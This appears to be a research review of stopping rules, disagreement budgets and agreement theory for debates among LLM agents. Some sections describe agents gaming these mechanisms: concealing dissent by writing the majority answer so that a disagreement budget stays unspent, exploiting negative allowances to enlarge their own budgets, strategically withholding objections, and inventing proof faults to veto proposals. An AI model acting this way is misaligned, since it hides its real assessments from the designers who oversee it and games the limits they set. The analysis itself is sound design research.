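The researchers also tried asking Llama for one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then whether to keep or change the answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 correct ones. The wording of the prompt may have caused this, but the responses still couldn't be used to tell which questions needed a debate. iMAD also requires an objection, but it examines how the model argues rather than whether the model changes its answer. That approach seems more promising, although nobody has shown that it works on small models like these.

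### More rounds or more agents

Once a debate has started, the simplest limit is a fixed number of rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared debate designs on 13 datasets and tested extra rounds on two of them. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on competition maths fell slightly after the first few rounds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on maths problems with images fluctuated without a clear gain.

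Adding agents to Du and colleagues' standard procedure looked more useful:

| Number of agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (%) | 53.4 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Maths with images (%) | 66.6 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that adding agents improves accuracy more reliably than adding rounds, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each score comes from 500 questions and has a margin of error of about four percentage points, larger than either increase from two agents to six. A vote over five independent samples scored 56.8% and 67.0% on the same datasets, almost the same as five agents that debated. The benefit of a larger panel may therefore come mostly from having more votes, in which case a tight limit on rounds would reduce accuracy very little.

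### Why stopping on agreement rewards agreement

With a fixed limit, agents debate an easy problem for as many rounds as a hard one. Many designs avoid this by stopping as soon as all the answers match. Agents who disagree then get another round, in which one may give way, but once they all agree they have no further chance to find an objection. If an agent conforms in round two and this makes the answers match, it can't change back in round three.

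Suppose in each round, a split panel has a 30% chance of agreeing on the right answer and a 20% chance of agreeing on a wrong one. After one round, half of the panels agree. After five rounds, 97% do, with 58% of all panels agreeing on the right answer and 39% on a wrong one. In every round, 60% of the new agreements are right, so the extra rounds produce more agreement without making it more reliable.

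The rule also makes agreeable agents cheaper to run. If a designer tunes the prompts to reduce cost, those that make agents give way sooner will look better, even if the designer never meant to encourage conformity. A fixed limit removes this pressure because every debate has the same number of rounds whether or not the agents agree. Agents can still conform within those rounds, as Shu's panels did after a single exchange.

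Judging a debate protocol by how fast it converges creates a similar problem. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, three agents, each running on a different model, forecast how 20 world events would affect US inflation. Each protocol ran for two rounds with five random seeds, for 100 debates in total. The convergence score is the proportional fall in the variance of the forecasts, and argument diversity is the average share of words that two responses don't have in common.

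| Protocol | Convergence | Argument diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see earlier messages from the same round | 0.434 | 0.663 |
| Agents see all messages from the previous round | 0.359 | 0.640 |
| As above, but a judge ranks agents and silences the lowest | 0.647 | 0.639 |
| Agents see no other messages | 0.325 | 0.717 |

The protocol with the judge converged fastest, by a statistically significant margin over each of the others. But the judge silences one of the three agents in the second round, and removing an outlying forecast can reduce the variance without any agent changing its mind. The faster convergence could therefore simply result from limiting who may dissent.

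The agents that saw no messages also appeared to converge, because the score counts any rise in variance as zero, so random falls in variance raise the average without being offset by random rises. Neither protocol without silencing differed significantly from this baseline. All three kinds of debate significantly reduced argument diversity, with no significant difference between them. The study didn't measure forecast accuracy, so it gives no reason to think that the fastest protocol is the best.

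### Whether agreement is worth stopping for

Stopping on agreement makes sense if agreement is a good sign that the answer is right. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, checked this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agents. After each round, Claude also acted as a judge and scored how closely the agents' positions matched, from 0 to 1. The stopping rule is a sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that researchers also use to decide when to end clinical trials. It keeps a running total

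Λ = Σ log [f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

over the rounds so far. Here s is the judge's score in a round, f₁ is the distribution of scores in debates that end with the right answer, and f₀ is the distribution in debates that end with a wrong one. With target error rates of 5%, the debate stops when Λ reaches 2.94 or −2.94, and after eight rounds at the latest.

| Method | Exam questions | Calls per question | School maths | Calls per question |
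|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 94.4% | 3 | 99.0% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 | 99.0% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 94.2% | 32 | 97.0% | 4.1 |

On the exam questions, the judge's scores averaged 0.95 when the debate ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 when it ended in a right one. The agents agreed strongly either way, so their agreement was almost useless for telling whether the answer was correct. The running total rarely reached either boundary, and 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round cap. On maths, the scores averaged 0.38 for wrong answers and 0.85 for right ones, and the test usually stopped after one round.

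None of the differences in accuracy are statistically significant, and the vote without debate used the least compute on both datasets. The estimates of f₀ are also uncertain because Morandi used only 40 questions per dataset to fit the two distributions. With accuracy this high, there were probably only two or three wrong answers among the exam questions and perhaps none or one among the maths problems. The clear separation on maths therefore needs confirmation on harder problems, which would produce more errors.

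### Stopping without agreement

A debate can also stop when its state no longer changes, as under MACI's plateau rule, so agents can finish without agreeing. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a design for two agents, ends the debate when disagreement is stable, meaning that both agents keep their answers across consecutive rounds or keep swapping answers with each other. The question then goes to a further stage. *SMADE-IE* (2026), which assigns types to pieces of information in a text, stops when one type is clearly ahead or when the probabilities barely change between rounds. The second condition matters for similar types, because neither may ever gain a clear lead.

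Stability doesn't show that the answer is right, since agents can settle on an error. Morandi simulated a rule that stops a debate when the judge's score changes by no more than 0.05, and found that it identified converged debates no better than chance. But the simulation draws every score independently, so the scores never settle and any small change between them is a coincidence. The result is therefore weak evidence about real debates, where each round builds on the last.

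*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) estimates correctness instead. At each round, its method finds the k most similar debates in a set of debates with known answers and calculates how often they ended with the correct one. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error and stops the debate only if the result is high enough. A unanimous panel would have to continue if similar panels had often been wrong.

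This takes a lot of data. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its basic form gives

lower bound = share correct − √[ln(1/δ) / 2k]

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too high. If 48 of 50 similar debates ended correctly and δ is 5%, the bound is only 0.79. Even if every similar debate ended correctly, a bound of 0.95 would require about 600 of them, and more once the method allows for checking after each round. The guarantee also assumes that debates that look similar are about equally reliable.

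The rules differ most clearly in how they treat a wrong unanimous panel and a panel that stays split:

| Rule | Wrong unanimous panel | Panel that stays split |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | Continues to the limit | Stops at the limit |
| Stop on agreement | Stops at once | Continues to any round limit |
| Stop on stability | Stops once answers repeat | Stops once answers repeat |
| Stop on estimated correctness | Continues if similar panels were often wrong | Continues unless similar panels were usually right |

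The benefit of stopping a debate at the right time also depends on how the system chooses its answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model both to end the debate and to pick the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the debaters, it scored 72.0% on multi-step reasoning questions. Accuracy was 62.0% when the debate always ran for three rounds and the moderator only picked the answer, and 66.2% when the moderator only chose when to stop and a majority vote picked the answer. The full system also scored highest on three other datasets and tied for first on a fourth.

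### Objections that must name a fault

An admissibility rule gives weight only to certain objections but doesn't limit how strongly agents can disagree. In the Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol, an objection must identify a specific technical fault, such as a missing case in a proof, and point to where it occurs. The protocol ignores objections based only on preference. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a test with six agents, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. The agents judged six designs for Byzantine consensus, which lets a network of computers agree even if some fail or send false messages.

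Each agent has its own speciality, such as proofs, simplicity or efficiency. It gives every proposal a score from 0 to 1 and lists any objections. Suppose one proposal gets 0.5 from the proof specialist, who objects that the safety proof omits a case, and at least 0.7 from the other five. With invented settings, the proposal would go through the protocol as follows:

1. An outside check confirms that the proposal meets the fixed requirements, including fault tolerance, a limit on the number of messages and an explanation of at most 500 words.
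2. The protocol compares it with the other proposals. It would reject this one if another did at least as well with every agent and better with one. None does.
3. It calculates each agent's regret, which is the gap between that agent's highest score for any proposal and its score for this one. The proof specialist gave another proposal 0.9, so its regret is 0.4. The limit is 0.5, so the proposal survives.
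4. In round one, all six agents must give at least 0.7, and only five do. In round two, five are enough.
5. The proposal now has enough support, but the objection about the proof still blocks it. The proof specialist must withdraw the objection or acknowledge a documented answer to it. If this doesn't happen before the rounds run out, the protocol rejects the proposal.

If the simplicity specialist merely disliked the design, the protocol would not count that as an objection, but the specialist's score could still defeat the proposal. A score below 0.7 would leave only four agents supporting the proposal in round two, and a low enough score would also break the regret limit. Unlike a majority vote, the rule lets one agent with a specific objection stop five others. Because the default is rejection, no agent can get a proposal accepted just by waiting for the rounds to run out.

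However, an objection only has to be checkable, not correct. A language model can invent a gap in a proof and cite a precise location for it. Since the objecting agent must accept the answer, a stubborn agent effectively has a veto. An agent that conforms too easily may instead withdraw a valid objection. The rule also suits technical faults much better than conflicts of values, where a serious objection may not point to any error.

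In the experiment, all six proposals failed when approval had to be unanimous, and all six passed when they needed only an average score of at least 0.6. The protocol accepted two. The agents then suggested changes to settings such as the regret limit and the support thresholds. Five of the six agents approved the changes, and the revised protocol accepted three proposals.

The procedure can run, and its results fell between those of a veto and an average. The study had no independent record of which proposals deserved acceptance, so it can't establish whether the procedure makes better decisions. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran each version once, on the same six proposals, and describe the work as a feasibility study. The increase from two to three means little because the agents revised the settings after seeing the first result. The protocol also combines several filters, and no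 test removed only the objection rule, so that rule's contribution is unknown.

All six proposals had passed the outside check, which was supposed to cover their proofs, but the proof specialists objected that some proofs were incomplete. Either the check missed real gaps and the objections were valuable, or the agents blocked sound designs over faults that didn't exist.

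## Cumulative budgets on disagreement

Most stopping rules look at where a debate stands now, or at whether the last few rounds changed anything. A cumulative disagreement budget also counts everything that came before. The system measures disagreement in each round, adds it to a running total, and takes a fixed action once the total reaches a ceiling B. If d(t) is the disagreement in round t, the total after T rounds is

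D(T) = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T)

and the action follows in the first round where D(T) is at least B. The system might stop and keep the latest answer, take a vote, escalate the question to a stronger model or a person, or abstain, which means giving no answer.

### How the total grows

Suppose three agents debate with a budget of B = 2, the measure is answer disagreement, and their opening answers count as round one. Two agents say A and the third says B, so two of the three pairs differ. While the agents keep these answers, each round adds 2/3 to the total, and the budget runs out in round three. The total doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a dissenter gets three rounds whether right or wrong. If all three agents give different answers, each round adds 1 and the budget runs out in round two.

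The most divided panels therefore get the shortest debates. This is an odd way to limit debate, because *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* found that debate did more good than harm only when all three sampled answers differed.

The number of rounds a lone dissenter gets also depends on the size of the panel. Among n agents, the dissenter is in n − 1 disagreeing pairs out of n(n − 1)/2, so each round adds 2/n to the total disagreement. With B = 2, the dissenter gets three rounds in a panel of three and seven in a panel of seven. Adding agents who side with the majority gives the dissenter more rounds, which the designer may not have intended.

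Two other limits are easy to confuse with a cumulative budget. A per-round ceiling limits disagreement within each round separately. A token budget limits the text that agents read and write, whether or not they disagree. The table shows when each limit would take effect if three agents never changed their answers and each round used 2,000 tokens.

| Panel | Ceiling of 0.8 per round | Disagreement budget of 2 | Budget of 12,000 tokens |
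|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Never | Never | Round 6 |
| One dissents | Never | Round 3 | Round 6 |
| All differ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |

A budget looks more attractive when disagreement shrinks during the debate. If each round multiplies the disagreement by a factor λ below 1, the total cannot exceed d(1)/(1 − λ). Belief divergence that starts at 0.56 bits and halves every round adds up to less than 1.12 bits, so a budget of 1.5 bits would never run out. If the divergence stayed at 0.56 bits, the same budget would run out in round three. The budget thus interrupts panels that are stuck and lets converging ones continue. But it also lets a panel continue converging on a wrong answer, and a panel that agrees on a wrong answer from the start uses none of the budget.

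### What happens when the budget runs out

The action at the end matters at least as much as the size of the budget. Suppose the lone dissenter holds its position for all three rounds, and the majority is right whenever the dissenter is wrong:

| Action | If the dissenter is right | If the dissenter is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The system gives a wrong answer | The system gives the right answer |
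| Keep the latest answer | The result depends on who spoke last | The result depends on who spoke last |
| Escalate | A good reviewer can correct the majority | The system pays for a review it didn't need |
| Abstain | The system avoids a wrong answer | The system withholds a right answer |

With a vote, the two majority agents only have to wait for the deadline. Unless the dissenter persuades one of them before then, the result is the same as if the panel had voted in round one. With escalation, a dissenter that holds out for three rounds has its objection sent to a reviewer. A designer could describe both systems as having "a disagreement budget of 2", although they treat a persistent dissenter very differently.

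This choice already arises in systems with ordinary resource limits. In *POIROT* (2026), agents investigate which of them caused a failure, and each agent can make at most eight model calls. If an agent hasn't voted by then, the program instructs it to vote immediately. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system where one model assigns work to others. When this model has used 90% of its budget, the program tells it to finish. If it continues until the budget runs out, the program submits the latest worker's output, even if the model would have chosen an earlier one.

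A system can also respond to repeated failures by using more computation. *AgentCollab* (2026) uses a small model for routine steps and hands control to a larger one when the small model's checks of its own work show no progress. The larger model gets more steps as consecutive failures add up, up to a maximum. Applied to debate, this approach would give a panel more scrutiny the longer it stayed divided, whereas a budget that ends in a vote gives it less.

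### What the nearest designs charge for

A short search in October 2026 found no experiment that caps accumulated contradiction and compares results with and without the cap, though one may exist. The closest published designs mostly penalize something other than accumulated contradiction.

*HEDGE* (2026) comes closest to deducting disagreements from a budget. Three to six agents take turns for at most 15 rounds, and each turn has a type, such as proposing, supporting, questioning or refuting. If an agent refutes a claim or strongly disagrees, the program opens a side discussion that continues until the agents settle on a consistent interpretation or an explicit resolution. Each side discussion uses up one of the 15 rounds, however long it lasts. An agent could avoid this deduction by phrasing its objection as a question. *HEDGE* doesn't show whether the deduction helps, because it is part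 of the debate set-up.

#### Tokens spent on reaching agreement

Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, study whether a panel of agents can agree before it uses up its token budget. Five agents with different jobs, such as security reviewer and cost optimiser, plan a piece of software. Each describes its position with six numbers between 0 and 1, one for each design choice. Disagreement D is the root-mean-square distance between the agents' positions and their average.

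While D is above a threshold η, every agent reads every other agent's proposal. Below the threshold, the program switches to a cheaper ring, where each agent reads only its two neighbours. Suppose a round multiplies disagreement by at most λ₁ in the full network and λ₂ in the ring. Starting from D₀, the panel then reaches a tolerance ε within K₁ + K₂ rounds, where

K₁ = ⌈log(η/D₀) / log λ₁⌉ and K₂ = ⌈log(ε/η) / log λ₂⌉

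and the brackets mean rounding up. If the rounds cost c₁ and c₂ tokens, a budget of K₁c₁ + K₂c₂ guarantees agreement before the tokens run out.

In a simulation, D₀ was 0.30, η was 0.1 and ε was 0.03. The factor was 0.25 for a full round, which used 600 tokens, and 0.724 for a ring round, which used 100. The formula allows one full round and four ring rounds, for a total of 1,000 tokens, but the simulated panel needed only three rounds and 800 tokens. With a budget of 650 tokens, the panel completed one round, which reduced disagreement by three quarters, and had too few tokens left for another.

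Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas then ran the procedure with real language models, which had to plan an emergency medical tracking app within 100,000 tokens. The table gives the number of rounds, with tokens in brackets:

| Model | Switching | Full network throughout | Ring throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 9 (41,727) | 12 (67,593) | 17 (60,858) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 (92,129) | 9 (94,984) | 18 (88,141) |
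| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 (84,944) | 9 (108,227) | 13 (81,364) |

Only Claude in the full network went over budget, and it stopped at a disagreement of 0.055, just above the tolerance of 0.05. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas had multiplied Gemini's token counts by 0.75 and Claude's by 0.45 to put all three models on the same scale. Before this adjustment, every Gemini and Claude run exceeded 100,000 tokens, and the failed Claude run used about 240,000, so which runs count as failures depends on the scaling.

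The agents also had instructions to move towards consensus in every round without giving up their core values. In tests without an explicit instruction to compromise, disagreement often rose, and the debates took many more rounds or ran out of tokens. The guarantee assumes that every round reduces disagreement, and here much of that reduction came from the prompt. Even with the instruction, disagreement among the GPT agents rose after rounds seven and nine in the full network.

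To use the formula, a designer also has to know λ and c before the debate, but Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas estimated them from a finished run. They didn't measure the quality of the plans either, so the experiment shows that switching networks can make agreement easier to reach, but not whether the agents agreed on good plans.

#### Outside checks

In *Graduated Dissent* (2026), the budget pays for outside evaluation, such as running a test suite or checking a proof with specialised software. These checks are useful because they don't share the models' blind spots, but they are too expensive to run on everything. If checking question i would provide ΔIᵢ of information about whether its answer is correct, at a cost cᵢ, the system should choose the checks that

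maximise Σ eᵢ ΔIᵢ subject to Σ eᵢ cᵢ ≤ B

where eᵢ is 1 if the system checks the question and 0 if it doesn't. This is the knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

For example, suppose the budget B is 10 and three checks would provide 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 bits while using 6, 5 and 5 units of it. The best choice is to skip the most informative check and run the other two, for 0.9 bits in total. If the questions arrive one at a time, though, a system that runs the first check won't have enough budget left for either of the others.

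The real gains are unknown in advance, so the protocol estimates them from disagreement. Two or more models answer separately, and a comparator, usually another language model, divides the difference between their answers by the amount of variation normal for the subject. What happens next depends on the result:

1. If the answers, main steps and assumptions match, the system accepts them.
2. If the difference is small for the subject, it accepts the majority position but flags the disagreement for a person.
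3. If the difference is large, each model writes the best case it can for the other's answer and then criticises that case. If they still disagree, the system runs the cheapest outside check that fits the dispute. If no check fits, a person gets the unresolved disagreement along with both arguments.

Disagreement here releases the budget instead of using it up, so the system is likely to consider a dissenter's substantial objection. The main weakness is that when the models make the same mistake, they agree, and the system accepts their answer at the first step without spending any money to check it. The comparator may also dismiss a real dispute as normal variation. The first version of the proposal contains no results, but it specifies a test on 1,000 derivations, 800 of them with one planted error, which would at least show how often the protocol accepts a wrong answer.

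#### Wrong actions

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* sets a budget for mistakes. The designer declares β, the largest acceptable share of questions on which the system acts by itself and is wrong. The method divides it into

β = δ + α + ε

Here δ covers the chance that the statistical estimate of reliability fails, ε covers information lost when the method summarises a debate in a few numbers, and α is what remains of β. The system acts once its lower bound on the probability of being correct reaches 1 − α. For instance, with β = 0.31, δ = 0.03 and ε = 0.02, α is 0.26 and the bound has to reach 0.74. If the bound doesn't reach the threshold within four rounds, the question goes to a person.

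The method summarises a debate by the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the runner-up. A persistent dissenter usually lowers both, which makes it more likely that a person will look at the question. On the four datasets where the method worked best, the results were:

| Dataset | Declared budget β | Error if the system always answers | Share acted on | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
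| LogiQA (logic) | 31% | 24% | 27.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 38% | 16% | 71.1% | 4.4% |
| ARC (school science) | 22% | 5% | 75.5% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 33% | 8% | 84.4% | 3.0% |

The paper emphasises that the method used only 9–12% of its budget, but a system that always answers would also have stayed within budget, because its error rate is lower than every budget in the table. The researchers set each budget as a multiple of the training error, and chose the multiple so that the method would use no more than about 10% of the budget in a training check.

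Deferring hard questions reduced the number of wrong actions. But simpler confidence thresholds, tuned to act on the same share of questions, came within 1.6 percentage points of the method's accuracy. The method adds a way to choose the operating point before deployment, provided its assumptions about similar debates hold. On MuSR, a smaller and harder dataset, it acted on only 9% of questions.

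#### Disagreement between two runs

The total that Abichandani and colleagues compute for two runs of one agent does add up disagreement itself. With a discount factor γ, it is

D = d(0) + γ d(1) + γ² d(2) + …

Discounting would greatly affect how long a debate budget lasts. With γ = 0.9, the lone dissenter from the earlier example would exhaust a budget of 2 in four rounds instead of three. With γ = 0.5, the total could never exceed 4/3, so the dissenter could keep disagreeing indefinitely.

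Markov's inequality also offers a way to choose the budget B. It applies because total disagreement can't be negative. If the average total is U, the probability that a total reaches B is at most U/B. For example, if past debates had an average total of 0.5, at most a quarter of similar debates could exhaust a budget of 2. A designer could use this bound without knowing how agents update their beliefs.

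Abichandani and colleagues use the total as a training reward for consistency, with no cap. On one set of tool-use tasks, training reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.672 to 0.317, so its runs agreed much more often. On another set, the score hardly changed (0.873 to 0.875), and the model's average progress on one task fell from 0.375 to 0.125 because training had reinforced a failure. Training a debate system to use little of its disagreement budget could cause the same problem, since agreeing on an error uses as little of the budget as agreeing on a correct answer.

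### The case for a ceiling and its weak points

One reason for a budget is that arguing costs money. If every agent reads every other agent's message, three agents do six readings per round and six agents do 30. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) notes this growing load and cites several studies in which self-correction or one long chain of reasoning matched or beat debate for the same amount of computation.

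In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe two agents in a research system that spent eleven days in a loop of asking each other for clarification, which led to a bill of $47,000. Ye and Tan propose contracts that limit an agent's tokens, calls, rounds, time and spending. When several agents share a task, their total consumption may not exceed the task's budget.

Ye and Tan tested this on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another running tests and asking for changes. Under the contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and their prompts showed how much they had used. Without it, they had six rounds and no token limit.

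| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract reduced token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. The average was far below the 50,000-token cap, so the shorter round limit and the budget messages probably caused most of the reduction. The pair also solved five fewer problems. That difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

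None of these savings required measuring disagreement. Two agents that agree at length can cost more than one that objects briefly, so a designer worried about cost should limit tokens or rounds directly. A disagreement budget saves money only indirectly, and it doesn't limit a unanimous panel that keeps talking.

A better argument for limiting disagreement is that later objections add less than earlier ones. Extra rounds often bring little benefit, and *Reading the Room* (2026) likewise found that most of the gain for its newly added agent came by round three. *Graduated Dissent* gives a theoretical reason. Let G be an answer, T whether it is correct, and Z the blind spots shared by the model that wrote it and the model that criticises it. If the critic's assessments depend only on G and Z, then for any number k of critiques A₁, …, Aₖ,

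I(T; A₁, …, Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another once we know the answer. The right-hand side doesn't grow with k, so after some point another critique from the same source can't help.

This argument supports limiting repetition, but a disagreement budget also limits new evidence. If the dissenter repeats its first objection in round two, the round counts 2/3 against the budget. If it instead runs a test and finds a bug, the round still counts 2/3 as long as the other agents haven't changed their answers. The bound no longer applies after the test, because the result contains information from outside the model. A fairer rule would count only objections that add nothing new, but a program would need a reliable way to distinguish new evidence from new wording. The mathematical limits on how much ideal reasoners can disagree don't solve this problem,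 because language models don't necessarily update like ideal reasoners.

Unlimited debate can also prevent agents from reaching a decision. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, agents wrote urgent messages for 24 crisis scenarios. One agent without limits got stuck evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished the same task. This is a strong reason to have some limit, but a maximum number of rounds would be enough. The agents that ran up the $47,000 bill may not have disagreed about anything. If so, a disagreement budget would not have stopped them.

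Delay is sometimes better than a decision. If an action is hard to reverse, such as deleting a database, an unresolved objection may be a good reason to wait for a person. A budget that ends in a vote would force the agents to decide without waiting.

Finally, a ceiling known in advance should make a system more predictable. The large drop in variance that Ye and Tan report supports this for resource limits. A disagreement budget is less predictable than a resource limit because the length of the debate depends on what the agents say. In the three-agent example, the debate lasts two rounds, three rounds or indefinitely. An agent that knows the ceiling may also be unable to plan around it. *BAGEN* (2026) treats estimating how much more budget a task needs as a separate ability from doing the task.

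A program also can't always enforce a token limit in time, because it can count the tokens a model call used only after the call ends. In Ye and Tan's tests, one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it. A disagreement budget has the same delay, because the program can measure a round's disagreement only after the agents have answered.

### How agents might waste or save an allowance

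A budget may also change what agents say. Nobody seems to have tested this for disagreement, so the argument relies mostly on reasoning about incentives. A prompt or a training reward can make a language model act as if it cares who wins a debate, even if it doesn't.

Suppose three agents share an allowance of six objections. If one agent raises five points about formatting, only one objection remains for an error in the calculation. That agent may simply object more readily than the others, without trying to sabotage the debate. But if an agent wants a particular result, whether it gains by using up the allowance depends on what happens when the objections run out. Agents in the majority gain if the debate then goes to a vote, while a dissenter gains if it goes to a reviewer.

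Separate allowances stop one agent from using up everyone else's objections. *Concordat* (2026) gives each agent its own allowance of tokens, tool calls and dollars. When an agent passes work to another, the program subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's, so they can't both use it. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance by assigning a negative one to another agent. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve, returning unused amounts to a shared pool, and capping requests. For disagreement, a shared pool would partly bring back the original problem, because the agents that object most would use the allowance left over by those that object least.

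Separate allowances also give agents a reason to withhold objections. An agent with one objection left might keep quiet about a moderate doubt in case it finds a more serious error later. If the debate ends first, the doubt is never raised. Several agents may also notice the same error and each wait for another to use an objection on it.

The closest evidence comes from agents that had to decide how much to spend on information. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), cheap evidence was enough for 72 of the tasks, but all three models tested spent more on those tasks when given larger budgets. Another 115 tasks required expensive research, which GPT-5.4 rarely paid for even when it had enough money. Models can therefore waste a budget on easy tasks and leave it unspent on hard ones. These agents weren't arguing with each other, so we can't tell how often this would happen in a debate.

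Agents can most easily conserve a disagreement budget by not expressing disagreement. If a lone dissenter still believes B but writes A, like the rest of the panel, no round uses any of the budget and the panel looks unanimous. The total then measures how willing agents are to object in writing, and the designer can no longer see the disagreement that the budget was supposed to manage.

Hiding the running total from the agents would remove some of this pressure, since they can't save an allowance they don't know about. But they also couldn't save an objection for when it matters most. A designer who tuned the prompts to save budget would still favour agents that give way early, as with rules that stop the debate on agreement.

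## Why ideal reasoners can disagree only so much

If two people start from the same assumptions, follow the rules of probability and honestly tell each other their estimates, there is a mathematical limit on how much they can disagree over the whole conversation. Ideal reasoners like these therefore don't need a disagreement budget. The limit is a useful comparison for AI debates, although language models may not meet its conditions.

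### Aumann's agreement theorem

A person's prior is the probability they give to each possibility before seeing any evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating the posterior from the prior and the evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, both update by Bayes' rule, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

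Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Alice and Bob both start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Alice gets heads, so she gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Bob gets tails, so he gives it a 1/3 chance. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw without being told, and both move to 1/2.

The proof starts with the smallest set of situations that Alice and Bob commonly know they are in. Alice's evidence divides this set into parts. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it must be the same number q₁ in every part. The probability of the event across the whole set is the average of these posteriors, so it is also q₁. The same argument for Bob gives q₂. With a shared prior, the event has only one probability across the set, so q₁ = q₂.

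Common knowledge is a stronger condition than knowing each other's posteriors. In another of Aumann's examples, four states are equally likely, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, yet they disagree. Their posteriors aren't common knowledge because Bob can't rule out state 3, where Alice wouldn't know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

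Talking resolves this disagreement. When Bob announces 1/3, he publicly rules out state 4. If Alice then repeats 1/2, her unchanged estimate rules out state 3, because in that state it would have dropped to 0 after Bob's announcement. Bob then moves to 1/2.

### How much disagreement a conversation can contain

The theorem doesn't limit how long such a conversation takes. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that it is fairly short. Aaronson had suspected that it could be absurdly long, which would have explained why honest and rational people still disagree.

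Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their exact expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1. Each speaker takes into account their own evidence and everything said so far. The announcements, in order, are e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on.

When Bob forms his next estimate, he already knows Alice's latest one. His own evidence may push him above or below it, but averaged over everything he might know, these moves cancel out:

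E[eₜ₊₁ | eₜ] = eₜ

If Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to equal her own on average. If she expected it to be higher, she would already have a reason to raise hers. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale, a term that also appears in work on language-model debate. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they are ideal reasoners, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, whereas most people would expect a small concession at best.

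Multiplying both sides by eₜ and averaging gives E[eₜ eₜ₊₁] = E[eₜ²]. We can then expand the squared gap between two successive announcements:

E[(eₜ₊₁ − eₜ)²] = E[eₜ₊₁²] − 2E[eₜ eₜ₊₁] + E[eₜ²] = E[eₜ₊₁²] − E[eₜ²]

The expected squared gap therefore equals the rise in the expected square of the estimate. When we add up the gaps over n announcements, everything cancels except the two ends:

total expected squared gap = E[eₙ²] − E[e₁²] ≤ E[X²] − (E[X])² = Var(X) ≤ 1/4

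The first inequality holds because the expected square of an estimate lies between the square of the average and the expected square of X. The last inequality holds because a quantity between 0 and 1 has the largest variance when it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

A gap of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total. The expected total is at most 0.25, so the expected number of such gaps is at most 25, no matter how much Alice and Bob know or how long they talk. A single conversation can contain more, but by Markov's inequality the chance of 100 or more gaps this large is at most a quarter.

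For example, suppose X starts at 0 and gains 2/3 if Alice's fair coin shows heads and 1/3 if Bob's does. Each sees only their own coin. If Alice has heads, she announces an estimate of 5/6. Bob now knows both coins and announces either 1 or 2/3, which differs from her estimate by 1/6. The gap is also 1/6 if Alice has tails. The expected squared gap is therefore 1/36, which equals the rise in the expected square of the estimate, from 13/36 to 14/36. After Bob's announcement, they agree.

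Aaronson bounds the number of messages needed for the two estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Until then, each message raises the expected square by more than δε². The expected square can't exceed 1, so at most 1/(δε²) messages are needed. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages. Subtracting the starting value, as in the derivation above, reduces the bound to 250.

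Instead of exact numbers, Alice and Bob can each send only "high", "medium" or "low" to show how their estimate compares with what an outsider who heard the conversation would estimate. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant. For N agents who can talk only to their neighbours in a network, the number of messages grows in proportion to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents.

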